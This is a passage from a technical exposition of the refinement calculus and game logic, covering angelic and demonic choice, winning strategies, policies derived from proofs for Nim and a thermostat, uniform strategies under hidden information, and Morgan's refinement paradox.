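Back and von Wright solve this by merging the strategies. They restrict each fᵢ to the configurations that can occur when the angel follows it from the start. In every configuration that at least one restricted fᵢ covers, the merged strategy makes the same move as one of the strategies that cover it. The angel may therefore switch strategies during a play, but only in configurations from which the new strategy also wins. Since every play is finite, switching cannot delay the win forever. Some fᵢ could have reached the final configuration, so the angel has won.

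Sequences need merging too. Suppose first that a strategy wins S ; T for the goal q from σ, and let p be the set of states in which S can end when the angel follows that strategy. Then the strategy wins S for the goal p from σ, and it wins T for q from every state in p. By the assumption about smaller contracts, σ is in S.p and p ⊆ T.q. Because S is monotonic, σ is in S.(T.q).

Conversely, if σ is in S.(T.q), the angel has a winning strategy for S with T.q as its goal. It also has a winning strategy for T from each state in T.q. It can combine these into one winning strategy for the sequence by following the first until S ends, then following the strategy for T from the state reached.

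### Existence without a method

If the demon has infinitely many options, merging requires infinitely many selections, and the proof gives no rule for making them. Back and von Wright rely on the axiom of choice, an axiom of set theory that guarantees such a selection exists even if nobody can describe it.

The theorem requires the axiom of choice in general. Suppose the demon picks one of infinitely many nonempty sets and the angel then has to name a member of it. The angel can always name one, so the rules put every starting state in S.q. A winning strategy for this game is a function that selects a member from each set, and the axiom of choice is the statement that such functions exist.

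A computer may be unable to follow a strategy that is easy to describe. Suppose the demon sets x to any natural number, and the angel then sets y to 0 or 1. The goal is y = 1 if program number x eventually halts and y = 0 otherwise. For every x, one of the two values is right, so the angel has a winning strategy from every starting state. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide for every program whether it halts, so no program can play this strategy.

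Bohrer and Platzer (2020), in *Constructive Game Logic*, exclude strategies of this kind by restricting what counts as a proof. An ordinary proof may argue that a condition is either true or false and give the angel a different move in each case, even if no computer can tell which case holds. In their logic, a proof can split into cases only on conditions a computer can decide, so any proof that the angel wins contains a strategy a computer can execute. The logic therefore lacks determinacy, the general law that one player or the other has a winning strategy.

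Ying (2003) proves a probabilistic version of the theorem, and *Differential Game Logic* (2014) proves a parallel result for hybrid games, which mix discrete moves with continuous motion.

### Hintikka's games for "there exists" and "for all"

Logicians already used winning strategies to explain when a sentence is true. In the 1930s Alfred Tarski defined the truth of a sentence in terms of its parts. "For all x there is a y such that R(x, y)" is true if, for every object a, there is an object b such that R(a, b). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leon Henkin suggested in the late 1950s that two players could choose these objects, and Jaakko Hintikka soon extended the idea to "and", "or" and "not". Player ∃ tries to make the sentence come out true, and player ∀ tries to make it come out false.

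| Sentence | Move in Hintikka's game | Counterpart in a contract |
|---|---|---|
| there is an x such that A | ∃ picks an object | angelic update |
| for all x, A | ∀ picks an object | demonic update |
| A or B | ∃ picks A or B | angelic choice |
| A and B | ∀ picks A or B | demonic choice |
| not A | the players swap roles | dual |

The player ∃ has a winning strategy exactly when the sentence is true by Tarski's definition. One of Back and von Wright's exercises shows how close the two kinds of game are. The demon sets x to any natural number, the angel then sets y to any natural number, and the goal is x = y. The angel can win by copying x, just as the sentence "for all x there is a y such that x = y" is true. If the angel has to move first, it loses, and the corresponding sentence, "there is a y such that, for all x, x = y", is false.

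Both theorems also depend on the axiom of choice. For Hintikka's games, the claim that the two definitions of truth agree is equivalent to that axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this to the requirement that a strategy specify a single move in each position. If strategies may allow several good moves in a position, the axiom is not needed.

A contract fixes only the moves and leaves the goal to be specified separately, whereas a logical sentence determines both the moves and who wins. This separation lets refinement compare two contracts across all possible goals. It also gives the angel an intelligible aim, since an agent in a contract wins by bringing about the goal q or by being released from its obligations. By contrast, Hintikka described ∃ as "myself" searching for an object and ∀ as a hostile Nature, which according to the encyclopedia is unconvincing because nothing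 in the game corresponds to searching.

### Parikh's game logic

Rohit Parikh separated the game from its goal before Back and von Wright did. *The Logic of Games and its Applications* (Parikh 2003, first published in 1985) treats a game as its legal moves alone and adds the starting state and the winning positions afterwards. Parikh writes (α)A for the claim that player I has a winning strategy in game α to make A true.

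His rules for choices, sequences and swapped roles are the same as those for ⊔, ⊓, ; and °. He remarks that, unlike in chess, a player without a legal move loses. As in the theory of contracts, a player who controls a repetition is responsible for ending it. He reduces games with many players to games between one player and all the others.

Back and von Wright start with the moves and prove that the predicate transformer follows from them. Parikh instead defines a game directly as a monotonic predicate transformer and offers moves and strategies as an informal explanation.

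Parikh also wanted a complete set of axioms and inference rules, meaning a fixed list that is enough to derive every true statement about games. The winning strategy theorem does not establish completeness, because it concerns whether σ is in S.q, not whether a particular set of rules can prove it. Parikh proved completeness for games in which the players never swap roles, and conjectured that adding one more axiom would give completeness for all games.

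*Completeness for Game Logic* (2019) appeared to confirm the conjecture. Its proof depended on the completeness of another proof system, Clo, but *A note on the incompleteness of Afshari & Leigh's system Clo* (2023) later showed that Clo is incomplete. *Complete Game Logic with Sabotage* (2024) obtains a complete system by adding axioms to Parikh's, but *Many-valued coalgebraic dynamic logics* (2025) still describes the completeness of Parikh's original axioms as an open question.

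Completeness is easier to achieve for a narrower language. Mamouras considers programs with while loops and both angelic and demonic choice, and statements of the form "from any state in p, the angel has a strategy that ensures q if the program ends". His rules can derive every such statement that follows from the given facts about the program's basic actions. But his angel also wins if the program runs forever, which Back and von Wright would count as a breach.

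## How is a program that makes the choices derived from the proof?

The winning strategy theorem guarantees that a strategy exists, but the agent also needs a rule for picking each move. Back and von Wright derive this rule from the proof that the game is winnable. The rule is a policy, a program without angelic choice that makes the agent's moves. They demonstrate the method on games in which two players take turns until one cannot move.

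### Writing a game as a loop

Such a game repeats the same kind of round over and over, so Back and von Wright write it as a loop,

while g do S

where S is one round. The players play another round as long as the condition g holds, and the loop stops once g is false. Formally, the loop is the least solution of X = if g then (S ; X) else skip. Within S, the agent's moves are angelic updates and its opponent's are demonic updates.

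As before, a player with no legal move loses. If g is false after a complete round, the game is a draw. Back and von Wright also call it a draw if play never ends.

They identify the wins by analysing the loop with the goal "false", which no final state satisfies, so a loop that stops normally cannot meet it. Endless play is a breach, as usual. The angel can therefore succeed only by being released from the contract, which happens when the demon has no legal move. In this kind of game, winning means being released, although release looked like a loophole when the contract was an agreement about work. However, the calculation does not separate draws from defeats, because neither achieves the goal.

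In Back and von Wright's simplest example, x is a natural number:

while true do [x := x′ | x′ < x] ; {x := x′ | x′ > x}

The demon lowers x, and then the angel raises it. If x starts at 0, the demon has no move and the angel wins at once. From any other start, the demon can always move, because the angel raises x above 0 after each of the demon's turns. Play goes on forever, so the winning region is {0}.

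### The game of Nim

Their main example is a version of Nim. Two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile, and whoever takes the last match loses. The angel moves first. The state is the number of matches, x, and the relation Move lets a player reduce x by one or two, but not below 0. The contract is

while true do [x ≠ 0] ; {Move} ; {x ≠ 0} ; [Move]

The angel wins if the demon takes the last match, because the assumption [x ≠ 0] is false when the angel's turn comes. The angel loses if it takes the last match itself, because that violates the assertion {x ≠ 0}.

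The winning region can be built up from the empty set, as in Hesselink's doubling game:

- The first step gives 0, where the assumption is false.
- The second adds 2 and 3. From either, the angel can leave one match, which the demon has to take.
- The third adds 5 and 6. From either, the angel can leave 4, and the demon then has to leave 2 or 3.

The steps continue with 8 and 9, then 11 and 12, and so on. They skip every number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, such as 1, 4, 7 and 10.

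The angel cannot win from those numbers. Whatever it takes, the remainder becomes 0 or 2. If the angel has not already lost by emptying the pile, the demon brings the remainder back to 1 by taking two matches when it is 0 and one when it is 2. The pile shrinks every round, so the angel eventually faces a single match and has to take it.

### Proving that the angel wins

To prove that the angel wins from all the other numbers, Back and von Wright use a rule for loops. The rule requires an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start of every round, and a variant, which is a quantity that gets smaller every round and cannot do so forever. The angel has a winning strategy for "while g do S" from every state in p if:

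- the invariant holds in every state in p;
- whenever the invariant holds, the angel can play the round so that the demon either runs out of moves or leaves a state in which the invariant holds again and the variant is smaller;
- g is true whenever the invariant holds.

The last requirement rules out a draw, because the loop cannot stop while the invariant holds. Although the loop has to continue and the variant cannot keep falling, the requirements are consistent if the demon eventually runs out of moves. When the variant has its lowest possible value, the angel must be able to leave the demon without a move in that round. From a state with a higher value, the angel either does the same or reaches a state with a lower value, from which it can win.

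For Nim, the invariant is "x mod 3 ≠ 1", where x mod 3 is the remainder when x is divided by 3, and the variant is x itself. The set p contains the states in which the invariant holds, and g is always true, so only the requirement about rounds needs work. Suppose that a round starts with n matches and that n mod 3 is not 1. The round has to end with x mod 3 ≠ 1 and x < n. Working backwards:

1. Before the demon moves, every legal reply must lead to such a state. If x mod 3 is 2, the demon can take one match and spoil the invariant. If x mod 3 is 0, it can take two. The angel therefore has to leave a pile with x mod 3 = 1 and x ≤ n.
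2. Before the angel moves, at least one legal move must lead to such a pile. If the remainder is 0 and the pile is not empty, taking two matches works. If the remainder is 2, taking one works.
3. If the pile is empty, the assumption is false and the angel has already won.

This covers every n with n mod 3 ≠ 1. Together with the demon's strategy above, it proves that the player to move wins exactly when the pile is not 1 modulo 3. The proof also shows that the angel has to leave a remainder of 1 on each of its turns.

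### Why a policy is not a refinement

In the contract for Nim, {Move} still offers both moves. To turn the angel's part into a program, we want to replace {Move} with an update {Q′} that offers only winning moves. But refinement adds angelic options or removes demonic ones, and this replacement removes angelic options.

The replacement can make the contract worse for some goals. From a pile of 6, {Move} can reach the goal "x = 5", but a policy that always takes two matches from 6 cannot. Refinement must preserve what the angel can achieve for every goal, but a Nim player cares about only one.

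Back and von Wright therefore justify the replacement with a separate lemma. Suppose that an invariant and a variant prove that the angel can win the game

while g do {Q} ; [R]

The same invariant and variant prove that it can still win after {Q′} replaces {Q}, provided that Q′ meets three conditions:

- Legality: every move that Q′ allows is also a move that Q allows.
- Availability: Q′ allows at least one move whenever the invariant holds.
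- Progress: if the invariant holds and the angel makes any move that Q′ allows, then every reply by the demon leaves the invariant true and the variant smaller.

Availability ensures that the angel has a move in Q′, and progress ensures that this move is good. The loop rule requires both in each round.

Each condition rules out a different kind of bad policy, as three faulty policies for Nim illustrate:

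| Policy | Condition it breaks | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Leave one match, whatever the size of the pile | legality | from 5 it takes four matches |
| Offer no move | availability | the angel is stuck |
| Take one or two matches, no matter which | progress | from 6 it may take one and leave 5 |

Each of these policies meets the other two conditions. The policy with no moves passes the progress test trivially, so without the availability condition the lemma would allow a miracle. Under the legality condition, the new game differs from the old one only in giving the angel fewer options, so the opponent keeps all its options.

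Progress has to hold for every move that Q′ allows, so it does not matter who chooses among them. Back and von Wright can therefore treat the remaining choice as demonic. If I is the invariant, {I} ; [Q′] specifies a program that makes the angel's choices, and ordinary refinement works again. A programmer may remove options from [Q′], as long as at least one remains wherever I holds.

### The policy for Nim

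A round of Nim also contains an assumption and an assertion, so Back and von Wright extend the lemma slightly. The availability and progress conditions then apply only when the pile is not empty. The progress condition requires the angel to leave at least one match and a remainder of 1.

The easiest way to find Q′ is to include every move that satisfies legality and progress:

x − 2 ≤ x′ < x and x′ > 0 and x′ mod 3 = 1

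Availability remains to be checked. If x mod 3 is 0, then x − 2 qualifies, and if x mod 3 is 2, then x − 1 qualifies. Only one move qualifies in each case, so no choice is left and the specification is equivalent to this program:

- If x > 0 and x mod 3 = 0, take two matches.
- If x mod 3 = 2, take one match.
- If x mod 3 = 1, abort.

The last line simply gives up, although a more useful policy would play on in case the opponent made a mistake.

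From a pile of 6, the policy takes two matches and leaves 4. The demon then has two possible replies:

- If it takes one and leaves 3, the policy takes two.
- If it takes two and leaves 2, the policy takes one.

Either way, one match remains and the demon has to take it. The next round starts with an empty pile, so the angel wins. The variant falls from 6 to 3 or 2, and then to 0. If the angel had taken only one match at the start, the demon could have reduced the pile from 5 to 4, leaving the angel in a losing position.

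The program chooses each move from the remainder alone, without searching through possible continuations, because the proof covers every reply. The method does not supply the invariant, so someone has to find it, which for Nim means noticing the pattern of remainders.

### Replacing a choice in its context

In *Implementing Angelic Nondeterminism*, Celiku and von Wright (2003) treat the problem more generally. They systematically transform an angelic choice into a demonic choice, or into no choice, so that the program no longer depends on an agent choosing intelligently. According to the abstract, this is generally not a refinement, but it can preserve correctness in a suitable context.

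The context is what is known before the choice and what has to be true afterwards. Take the earlier choice x := x + 1 ⊔ x := x + 2:

- If x is 0 and the goal is x = 2, the program can simply use x := x + 2.
- If x may be 0 or 1 and the goal is still x = 2, the program needs a test. It adds 2 when x is 0 and 1 otherwise.
- If x is 0 and the goal is "x is positive", both options work. The angelic choice can become a demonic one, and anyone may make it.

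In each case, the replacement may do worse for other goals or from other starting states, but those do not arise in that context.

Mamouras explains why refinement fits this task awkwardly. Refinement normally allows two kinds of improvement, removing the demon's options and adding options for the angel. In a game, the interaction between the angel and the demon is fixed in advance, so whoever implements the angel cannot remove the demon's options, and giving the angel more would change the rules of the game. He also notes that Celiku and von Wright do not discuss whether their rules are complete.

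### Proofs that produce the program

Mamouras's own system builds the program while the proof is being written. It is a version of Hoare logic, in which rules derive facts about a program from facts about its parts. Each statement that the angel can ensure q from any state in p, if the game f ends, now comes with a program that carries out the strategy and contains no angelic choice. Each rule of proof also builds the matching piece of program, where s and t are programs for the smaller statements:

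| Step in the proof | Resulting program |
|---|---|
| The angel can reach the goal in f, so it can in f ⊔ h | s, the program for f |
| The angel can reach the goal in both f and h, so it can in f ⊓ h | s ⊓ t |
| The angel can reach a midpoint in f and the goal from there in h, so it can in f ; h | s ; t |
| The angel can preserve an invariant in f, so it can in "while g do f" | while g do s |
| The angel can reach the goal in f from p₁ and from p₂, so it can from either | if p₁ then s else t |

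The rule for ⊔ discards the option the proof did not use. The rule in the last row creates the tests that let a policy respond differently in different states.

Mamouras proves that the rules are sound. If the resulting program starts in a state in p and terminates, q holds at the end. The program also guarantees only what the angel could have guaranteed in the original game. This second property serves a similar purpose to the legality condition. It also reverses the usual direction of refinement, because the original game can achieve at least as much as the program that implements it.

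Because his rules are complete, any statement that follows from the given facts about the basic actions has a proof that produces a program that plays the angel's strategy. The given facts might include, for example, that an action turns an even number into an odd one.

Mamouras proves completeness both for basic actions that may contain an angelic choice and for basic actions that contain none. Suppose an action can ensure q and can also ensure r. If it contains no angelic choice, it ensures both at once, by Dijkstra's conjunctivity law. Otherwise, the angel may have to choose between q and r. Mamouras therefore adds the conjunctivity law as an extra rule only when no basic action contains an angelic choice. The rules for building programs have the same restriction, because a program cannot settle a choice hidden inside an action that it runs as a single step.

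With this restriction, deciding whether a statement follows from the given facts is EXPTIME-complete. An algorithm can always find the answer in time that grows exponentially with the length of the problem, but no algorithm can do so in polynomial time in every case. The two halves of Mamouras's proof use games in different ways:

- For the upper limit, he turns the problem into a game on a finite graph. With k yes-or-no tests, there can be 2ᵏ combinations of answers, so the graph may be exponentially large, but an algorithm can solve the game in time polynomial in the size of the graph.
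- For the lower limit, he encodes alternating Turing machines with limited memory. These are abstract computers with two kinds of branching, which he represents as angelic and demonic choices.

So a computer can answer these questions without anyone guessing an invariant, but the work may double with each additional test. Mamouras's language has only finitely many tests, whereas the invariant for Nim covers piles of every size.

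### A temperature controller

Mamouras demonstrates the method on a controller that has to keep a room at 67, 68 or 69 degrees Fahrenheit. The temperature starts at 68. In each round, the demon first changes it by at most one degree, and the angel then sets the system to heat, cool or off. The temperature cannot fall while the system is heating or rise while it is cooling. When the system is off, the temperature can rise, fall or stay the same.

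The loop runs as long as the temperature is in range. Its invariant is that the temperature is in range, that the system is heating if the temperature is 67, and that it is cooling if the temperature is 69. From any state that satisfies the invariant, the demon cannot push the temperature out of range. The angel then has to restore the invariant, and the proof considers each temperature separately:

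- At 67, it chooses heat.
- At 69, it chooses cool.
- At 68, it chooses off.

Combining these cases produces the controller "if t = 67 then heat, else if t = 69 then cool, else off". At 68, any of the three settings would satisfy the invariant, so a different proof could have produced a different controller.

The goal in this example is "false", as it was in Nim, but it has almost the opposite meaning. In Nim, the angel has to leave the demon without a move after finitely many rounds. Here, the angel succeeds by keeping the loop running forever, because the loop would end only if the temperature went out of range.

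Mamouras proves only partial correctness, under which an endless run counts as a win for the angel. This suits a thermostat, which only has to avoid bad states, but it is too weak for an agent that has to finish a task. In Hesselink's game, for instance, endless doubling from 1 would count as success. A policy derived this way may therefore need a separate proof that it finishes.

### Constructive proofs as strategies

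Bohrer and Platzer require the player who controls a loop to end it after finitely many rounds. Their constructive proofs supply tests that a computer can carry out, as well as the angel's other moves. For example, if the angel has to pick a number, the proof must include an expression that computes it.

Bohrer and Platzer illustrate this with cake-cutting, where one player cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. A proof that the cutter can get at least half has to specify where to cut, and only an even division works. A proof that the other player can get at least half has to include a comparison of the two pieces. A computer can make this comparison because they restrict sizes to rational numbers. It cannot always decide whether two arbitrary real numbers are equal.

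For a loop that the angel controls, the proof needs an invariant and a quantity that decreases to zero, and it must show that the goal holds when the quantity reaches zero. The corresponding strategy is to repeat the round until the quantity is zero. Another of their examples shows why the angel may need to observe the game during play. A counter starts at 10. In each round the demon lowers it by 1 or 2, and the angel wins if it stops the loop with the counter at 0, 1 or 2. The angel can always win by stopping as soon as the counter is at most 2. Fixing the number of rounds in advance would not guarantee a win, because the counter may still be at 5 or above after five rounds or fewer, and may be below 0 after six or more.

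Bohrer and Platzer also analyse Nim, but allow players to take up to three matches. A pile is now losing for the player about to move if it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. From any other pile, that player can reach a turn with 2, 3 or 4 matches left and then leave the opponent one match. From a losing pile, the opponent can restore the remainder of 1 in every round. The proof for the opponent needs an invariant but no decreasing quantity, because the opponent does not decide how long the loop continues.

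Bohrer and Platzer also describe, only on paper, an algorithm that extracts a player's winning strategy from a proof that the player can win. The strategy is part of the proof, so the description of the game does not change. Back and von Wright, by contrast, write the policy into the game by replacing the angel's update. *Refining Constructive Hybrid Games* (2020) argues that keeping strategies in proofs makes the description of a game shorter and easier to trust. If the description is wrong, even a correct proof guarantees nothing about the intended game.

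*Constructive Hybrid Games* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2020) extends the approach to games that combine discrete choices with continuous motion. A proof that a player can win again corresponds to a program that plays the winning strategy, so people can find a strategy by proving that one exists. No algorithm can do this in every case, but people routinely complete such proofs with the help of software.

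## What must an agent know to choose as the angel does?

The policies derived from proofs all read the state before they move. The Nim program computes a remainder, and the temperature controller tests the temperature. Each also serves a single goal, and its author wrote it after proving which moves keep that goal achievable. The angel of the calculus has these advantages from the start: it knows its goal before it chooses, it sees the whole state, and it never takes an option that gives up a win it could still have. A real agent may lack any of the three, but S.q is the same whether or not it does.

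### A goal fixed in advance

Starting from x = 0, an agent can use the contract x := x + 1 ⊔ x := x + 2 to establish either x = 1 or x = 2, but it must know which one it wants before it chooses. If it takes the first option and then learns that its goal was x = 2, it can no longer reach that goal.

Refinement also relies on the intelligent choice that the transformations in *Implementing angelic nondeterminism* remove. The angel can ignore an option that does not suit its goal, so adding a disastrous option does no harm, and S ⊔ abort equals S. If an agent chooses without regard to its goal, an analyst has to treat its choice as demonic. S ⊓ abort equals abort, so adding the same option ruins the contract.

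### Looking ahead instead of backtracking

An agent can know its goal and see the whole state and still choose badly. In Nim with six matches, both moves are legal and neither loses immediately, but only taking two preserves a guaranteed win. To choose as the angel does, the agent must know which states are winning for the rest of the contract. If U is the rest of the contract and q is the goal, these states form the set U.q, and the angel picks an option from which it can reach one of them.

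Floyd's choice points get by with less. Take the contract

(x := 1 ⊔ x := 2) ; {x = 2}

A program in Floyd's style may set x to 1, fail at the condition, restore the old value and set x to 2. Failure is a normal part of its search, but for the angel a false assertion is a breach that ends the game, so it sets x to 2 the first time. Ribeiro reports that Ward and Hayes stressed this difference in their 1991 work on applications of angelic nondeterminism. The angel of the refinement calculus can look ahead and avoid divergence wherever possible. It does this at explicit choice points and at every other angelic construct, including an assignment whose value it picks.

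The two methods give the same result in the example but can differ in other cases. If the first option is an endless loop, the angel avoids it, but a program that tries the options in order enters the loop and never reaches a failure that would make it backtrack. Running the options in parallel, which Ribeiro mentions as another way to implement angelic choice, avoids this problem.

Neither method helps if a trial has effects that nobody can reverse. Ribeiro met this difficulty when he added angelic choice to a theory of processes that interact with their surroundings through events. In one of his examples, the angel chooses between performing event a and then running out of control, and performing event b and then finishing normally. If a and b are the same event, the angel performs it and finishes normally. If they differ, his first theory still allows the process to perform a and then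 run out of control, because the record of past events can only grow. He therefore built a second theory in which a process that might run out of control can undo its history. An agent that sends messages or spends money cannot undo those actions, so it has to choose correctly the first time.

### The order of the moves

Looking ahead does not mean foreseeing what the demon will do. In the earlier game with the goal x = y, the angel could win by copying x, but only if the demon moved first. Now let both players pick from the same nonempty set of values, X. In the first game, the demon moves first:

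[x := x′ | x′ ∈ X] ; {y := y′ | y′ ∈ X}

The angel again wins from every starting state by copying x. In the second game the angel moves first:

{y := y′ | y′ ∈ X} ; [x := x′ | x′ ∈ X]

The angel wins if X has one member but loses from every starting state if X has two or more, because the demon can then always pick a value other than y.

The angel looks ahead equally well in both games. In the second, it knows every reply the demon could make, but not which one the demon will make. A program that backtracks to change y while x stays fixed wins only the first game, because it makes its final choice after the demon has moved. For example, it could set y to 0, read x as 1 after the demon's move, and then go back and change y.

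The demon also looks ahead. The contract (x := 1 ⊓ x := 2) ; [x = 2] equals x := 2, because if the demon set x to 1, the assumption [x = 2] would fail and the angel would be released from the contract.

The same pair of games describes an agent that is unsure of its goal. Let x be a target set by someone else, and let y be the agent's attempt to meet it. The agent can always meet the target if it learns x before choosing y, but if it has to choose y first, it can guarantee success only when there is just one possible target.

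### Hidden state

If we keep the first order, with X = {0, 1}, but hide x from the agent, S.q still contains every starting state, because the rules for S.q do not depend on who can see what. But an agent that cannot see x must pick the same y whether x is 0 or 1, so it loses when x is the value it did not pick.

Back and von Wright justify demonic choice by hidden information. A server's choice is demonic because the client cannot see the server's internal state. This fits poorly with letting the client's strategy depend on every variable once the server has moved, including those the server hides.

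Researchers studying groups of agents ran into the same problem in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a logic for stating what agents can bring about over time, whatever the others do. Its extension ATEL added statements about what agents know. Jamroga (2003), in *Some Remarks on Alternating Temporal Epistemic Logic*, pointed out that an agent in ATEL can base its strategy on the current state of the whole system, even if it should be uncertain about that state. Herzig and Troquard, in *Knowing How to Play*, trace ATEL's counterintuitive results to the strategies that an agent applies in worlds it cannot tell apart.

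The remedy is to require uniform strategies, a notion Jamroga and van der Hoek developed in *Agents that Know How to Play* (2004). A strategy is uniform if it gives the same move in any two situations the agent cannot tell apart.

*Constructive Knowledge* gives the example of a banker who knows the code of a safe and changes it from time to time, and a robber who does not know it. In contract form, the banker sets c to some code, the robber enters a code g, and the robber's goal is g = c. If codes have four digits, there are 10,000 possible states, and the robber has a winning move in each, but no single entry wins in more than one.

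Uniformity alone is still too weak a test. Suppose that the code is already 4711 when the game starts. "Enter 4711" is a uniform strategy, since it gives the same move everywhere, and it wins from the actual state. But the robber has no reason to pick it over the other 9,999. Three claims about an agent are therefore easy to confuse:

- Some uniform strategy wins from the actual state.
- The agent knows that it could win, because every state it considers possible has a winning strategy.
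- One uniform strategy wins from every state that the agent considers possible.

Only the first two are true of the robber. The third is the only one that meets the requirement in *Constructive Knowledge* that an agent with an ability should have enough control and knowledge to identify and execute a strategy. It is also hard to check. According to *Synthesis and Verification of Uniform Strategies*, the problem can be as hard as PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

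In the proof of the winning strategy theorem, when S is followed by T, the angel's strategy for T depends on the state reached after S, so the angel must be able to see that state. An agent that cannot identify the state does not know which strategy to follow. The theorem holds for a player who can see everything.

Back and von Wright describe a form of angelic choice that works like a menu in a program, where conditions on the state determine which items are available. If an item is available only when a hidden variable is 1, a user who sees the menu learns the variable's value. A user who cannot see which items are available may pick an unavailable one and breach the contract. Ågotnes's *Action and Knowledge in Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* discusses the requirement that excludes both cases: the same actions should be available in all states an agent cannot tell apart.

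### Moving the choice earlier

In the game with hidden x, an analyst can get the right answer without changing the calculus by moving the agent's choice before the demon's. The agent's y cannot depend on x, so the agent can guarantee a win only if one y is right for every x, which is the condition the rules compute for the reversed order. The reversal also lets the demon see y before it picks x, but this doesn't affect the guarantee, which has to hold for every x anyway.

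The repair works if the agent learns nothing between the earlier position and the later one, and if neither move changes a variable that the other depends on. It fails when the agent sees part of what the demon did. Suppose the demon picks x from 0, 1, 2 and 3, the agent learns only whether x is odd or even, and the agent then picks y from the same four numbers. Consider two goals, "y = x mod 2" and "y = x":

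| Order of moves in the contract | y = x mod 2 | y = x |
|---|---|---|
| demon picks x, agent picks y | win | win |
| agent picks y, demon picks x | loss | loss |
| demon picks odd or even, agent picks y, demon picks x to match | win | loss |

The real agent can achieve the first goal but not the second, so only the last row is right. That row splits the demon's move into two parts, and the agent chooses after the part it can see and before the part it cannot see.

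No ordering of the choices correctly models two allies who see different things. Suppose the demon sets x and z, one ally sees only x before setting a, and the other sees only z before setting b. In any contract, x has to come before a, and z before b. Whichever ally chooses last therefore does so after both x and z are set, and the calculus lets that ally use both. If b comes last, the allies can apparently guarantee b = x, although the ally who sets b never sees x. The same problem arises with a single agent that forgets x before it sees z.

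A more general repair works for a single agent that forgets nothing. The analyst adds to the state the set of values that the hidden variable may still have, as far as the agent can tell. An observation shrinks the set, and the agent wins if the goal holds for every value left in it. The ordinary rules apply again because the agent can see this set. However, the number of possible sets grows quickly, and a variable with 20 possible values gives more than a million of them.

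### Morgan's refinement paradox

Carroll Morgan uses such a set to solve a related problem, in which an implementer makes the choice and someone else is supposed to stay ignorant. For example, a program that prints a customer's PIN on a receipt satisfies a specification that allows a shop's computer to print any four-digit reference number there.

Morgan (2007), in *The Shadow Knows*, states the problem with a visible variable v and a hidden variable h, both with values in a set T. The specification is "choose v from T", a demonic choice. Refinement allows a programmer to remove demonic options, and v := h keeps exactly one option in each state, so it refines the specification. An observer who learns nothing about h from the specification can therefore learn its exact value from the program. Morgan calls this the refinement paradox. In an earlier paper, also titled *The Shadow Knows*, he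 credits it to a 1988 paper by Jacob on security specifications.

The classical definition of refinement does not rule out the leak because it preserves only goals, which are sets of final states. Whether an observer knows h depends not only on the final values of v and h but also on which other values of h are consistent with what the observer saw.

Morgan therefore adds a third component to the state, the shadow H, which is the set of values that h might have as far as the observer can tell. Each statement changes H in its own way:

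| Statement | New value of H |
|---|---|
| v := E | the values in H that would have produced the v that the observer sees |
| h := E | the results of evaluating E for each value in H |
| choose h from {0, 1} | {0, 1} |
| h := 0 ⊓ h := 1 | {0} or {1}, because the observer sees which assignment ran |

His new refinement relation compares outcomes of the form (v, h, H). A program refines a specification if, for every outcome of the program, the specification has an outcome with the same v and h and the same or a smaller shadow H, so an implementation may leave the observer more ignorant than the specification would but cannot leave the observer less ignorant.

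This blocks the paradox. Let T be {0, 1} and h be 0, and suppose the observer knows nothing about h, so H is {0, 1}. The specification can end in (0, 0, {0, 1}) or (1, 0, {0, 1}). The program v := h ends in (0, 0, {0}). The specification's only outcome with the same v and h has a larger shadow, so the refinement fails. It would succeed if H were {0} at the start, since an observer who already knows h learns nothing.

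In the earlier paper, Morgan also tests the relation on a protocol in which three cryptographers find out whether one of them paid for dinner, without revealing who. Each pair flips a coin, marked 0 and 1, that the third cannot see. Each cryptographer then adds the two coins he can see, plus 1 if he paid, and announces whether the total is odd. Each coin counts towards two totals, so the coins cancel out and the number of odd totals is odd exactly when one of them paid. Morgan derives this protocol using only ignorance-preserving steps.

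He then considers a variant in which each cryptographer adds one coin to his bit and subtracts the other. The coins still cancel, so classical refinement accepts the variant. The new relation rejects it because a cryptographer who paid and whose coins are 1 and 0 may have to announce 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, which nobody who did not pay can announce.

### What the repair costs

Morgan wants programmers to be able to refine one part of a program without searching the rest for hidden variables. He therefore keeps every classical refinement that involves only visible variables, along with structural changes such as regrouping a sequence. This forces him to assume a more powerful observer than he began with.

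Take an observer who sees v only before and after the program runs, and ask whether v := h ; v := 0 reveals h. Morgan adds "choose v from T" at the end and reasons as follows:

1. Regrouping gives v := h, followed by the pair "v := 0 ; choose v from T".
2. The pair equals "choose v from T", because the second statement overwrites v at once.
3. One way to choose v is to leave it alone, so v := h ; skip refines the result.
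4. That program is simply v := h, which reveals h.

Since no step may reduce the observer's ignorance, the original program must already have revealed h. We must therefore assume that the observer remembers every earlier value of v, so overwriting a leaked secret never makes it safe again. A similar argument shows that we must assume the observer sees which branch ran. For this reason, h := 0 ⊓ h := 1 reveals h while "choose h from {0, 1}" does not, although the two are equal in the classical calculus. A program that is safe against a more forgetful observer may therefore fail Morgan's test.

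Memory matters just as much to an agent that has to act. Suppose v := h ; v := 0 runs, and the agent then has to set y equal to h. If it remembers the value first assigned to v, it wins. If it looks only at what is visible now, it sees v = 0 whatever h is, and cannot guarantee a win unless h has only one possible value. The angel doesn't need this memory because it can see h.

Morgan's earlier paper covers one observer and leaves out loops, concurrency and probability. The shadow records what an observer could work out, but the programming language in both papers has only demonic choices, so no agent uses that knowledge to choose a move.

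## Can the model express choosing well when winning cannot be guaranteed?

The robber who has to guess a four-digit code cannot be sure of opening the safe, but entering some code is still better than entering none. The calculus cannot express that difference, because S.q does not distinguish between states without a guaranteed win.

A very small contract shows the problem. The goal is x = 1, and the angel chooses between two options:

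- A = x := 1 ⊓ x := 0
- B = x := 0

The angel reaches its goal of x = 1 with A unless the demon picks 0, and it always fails with B. It should therefore choose A, but the winning region is empty for A, for B, and for the contract A ⊔ B that offers both.

The refinement order even ranks B above A (A ⊑ B), because removing one of the demon's options turns A into B. So A ⊔ B equals B, and giving the angel the sensible option, A, adds nothing. Since "A or B" and "B alone" have the same predicate transformer, no calculation that starts from the transformer can recover the reason for preferring A, which remains only in the moves of the game.

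### Grading the goal

With a yes-or-no goal, a near miss also counts the same as a disaster. The analyst can partly make up for this within the calculus by using several goals. If higher values of x are better, the analyst calculates, for each number k, the states from which the angel can ensure x ≥ k. The largest k that works from a given state is the best result the angel can guarantee there.

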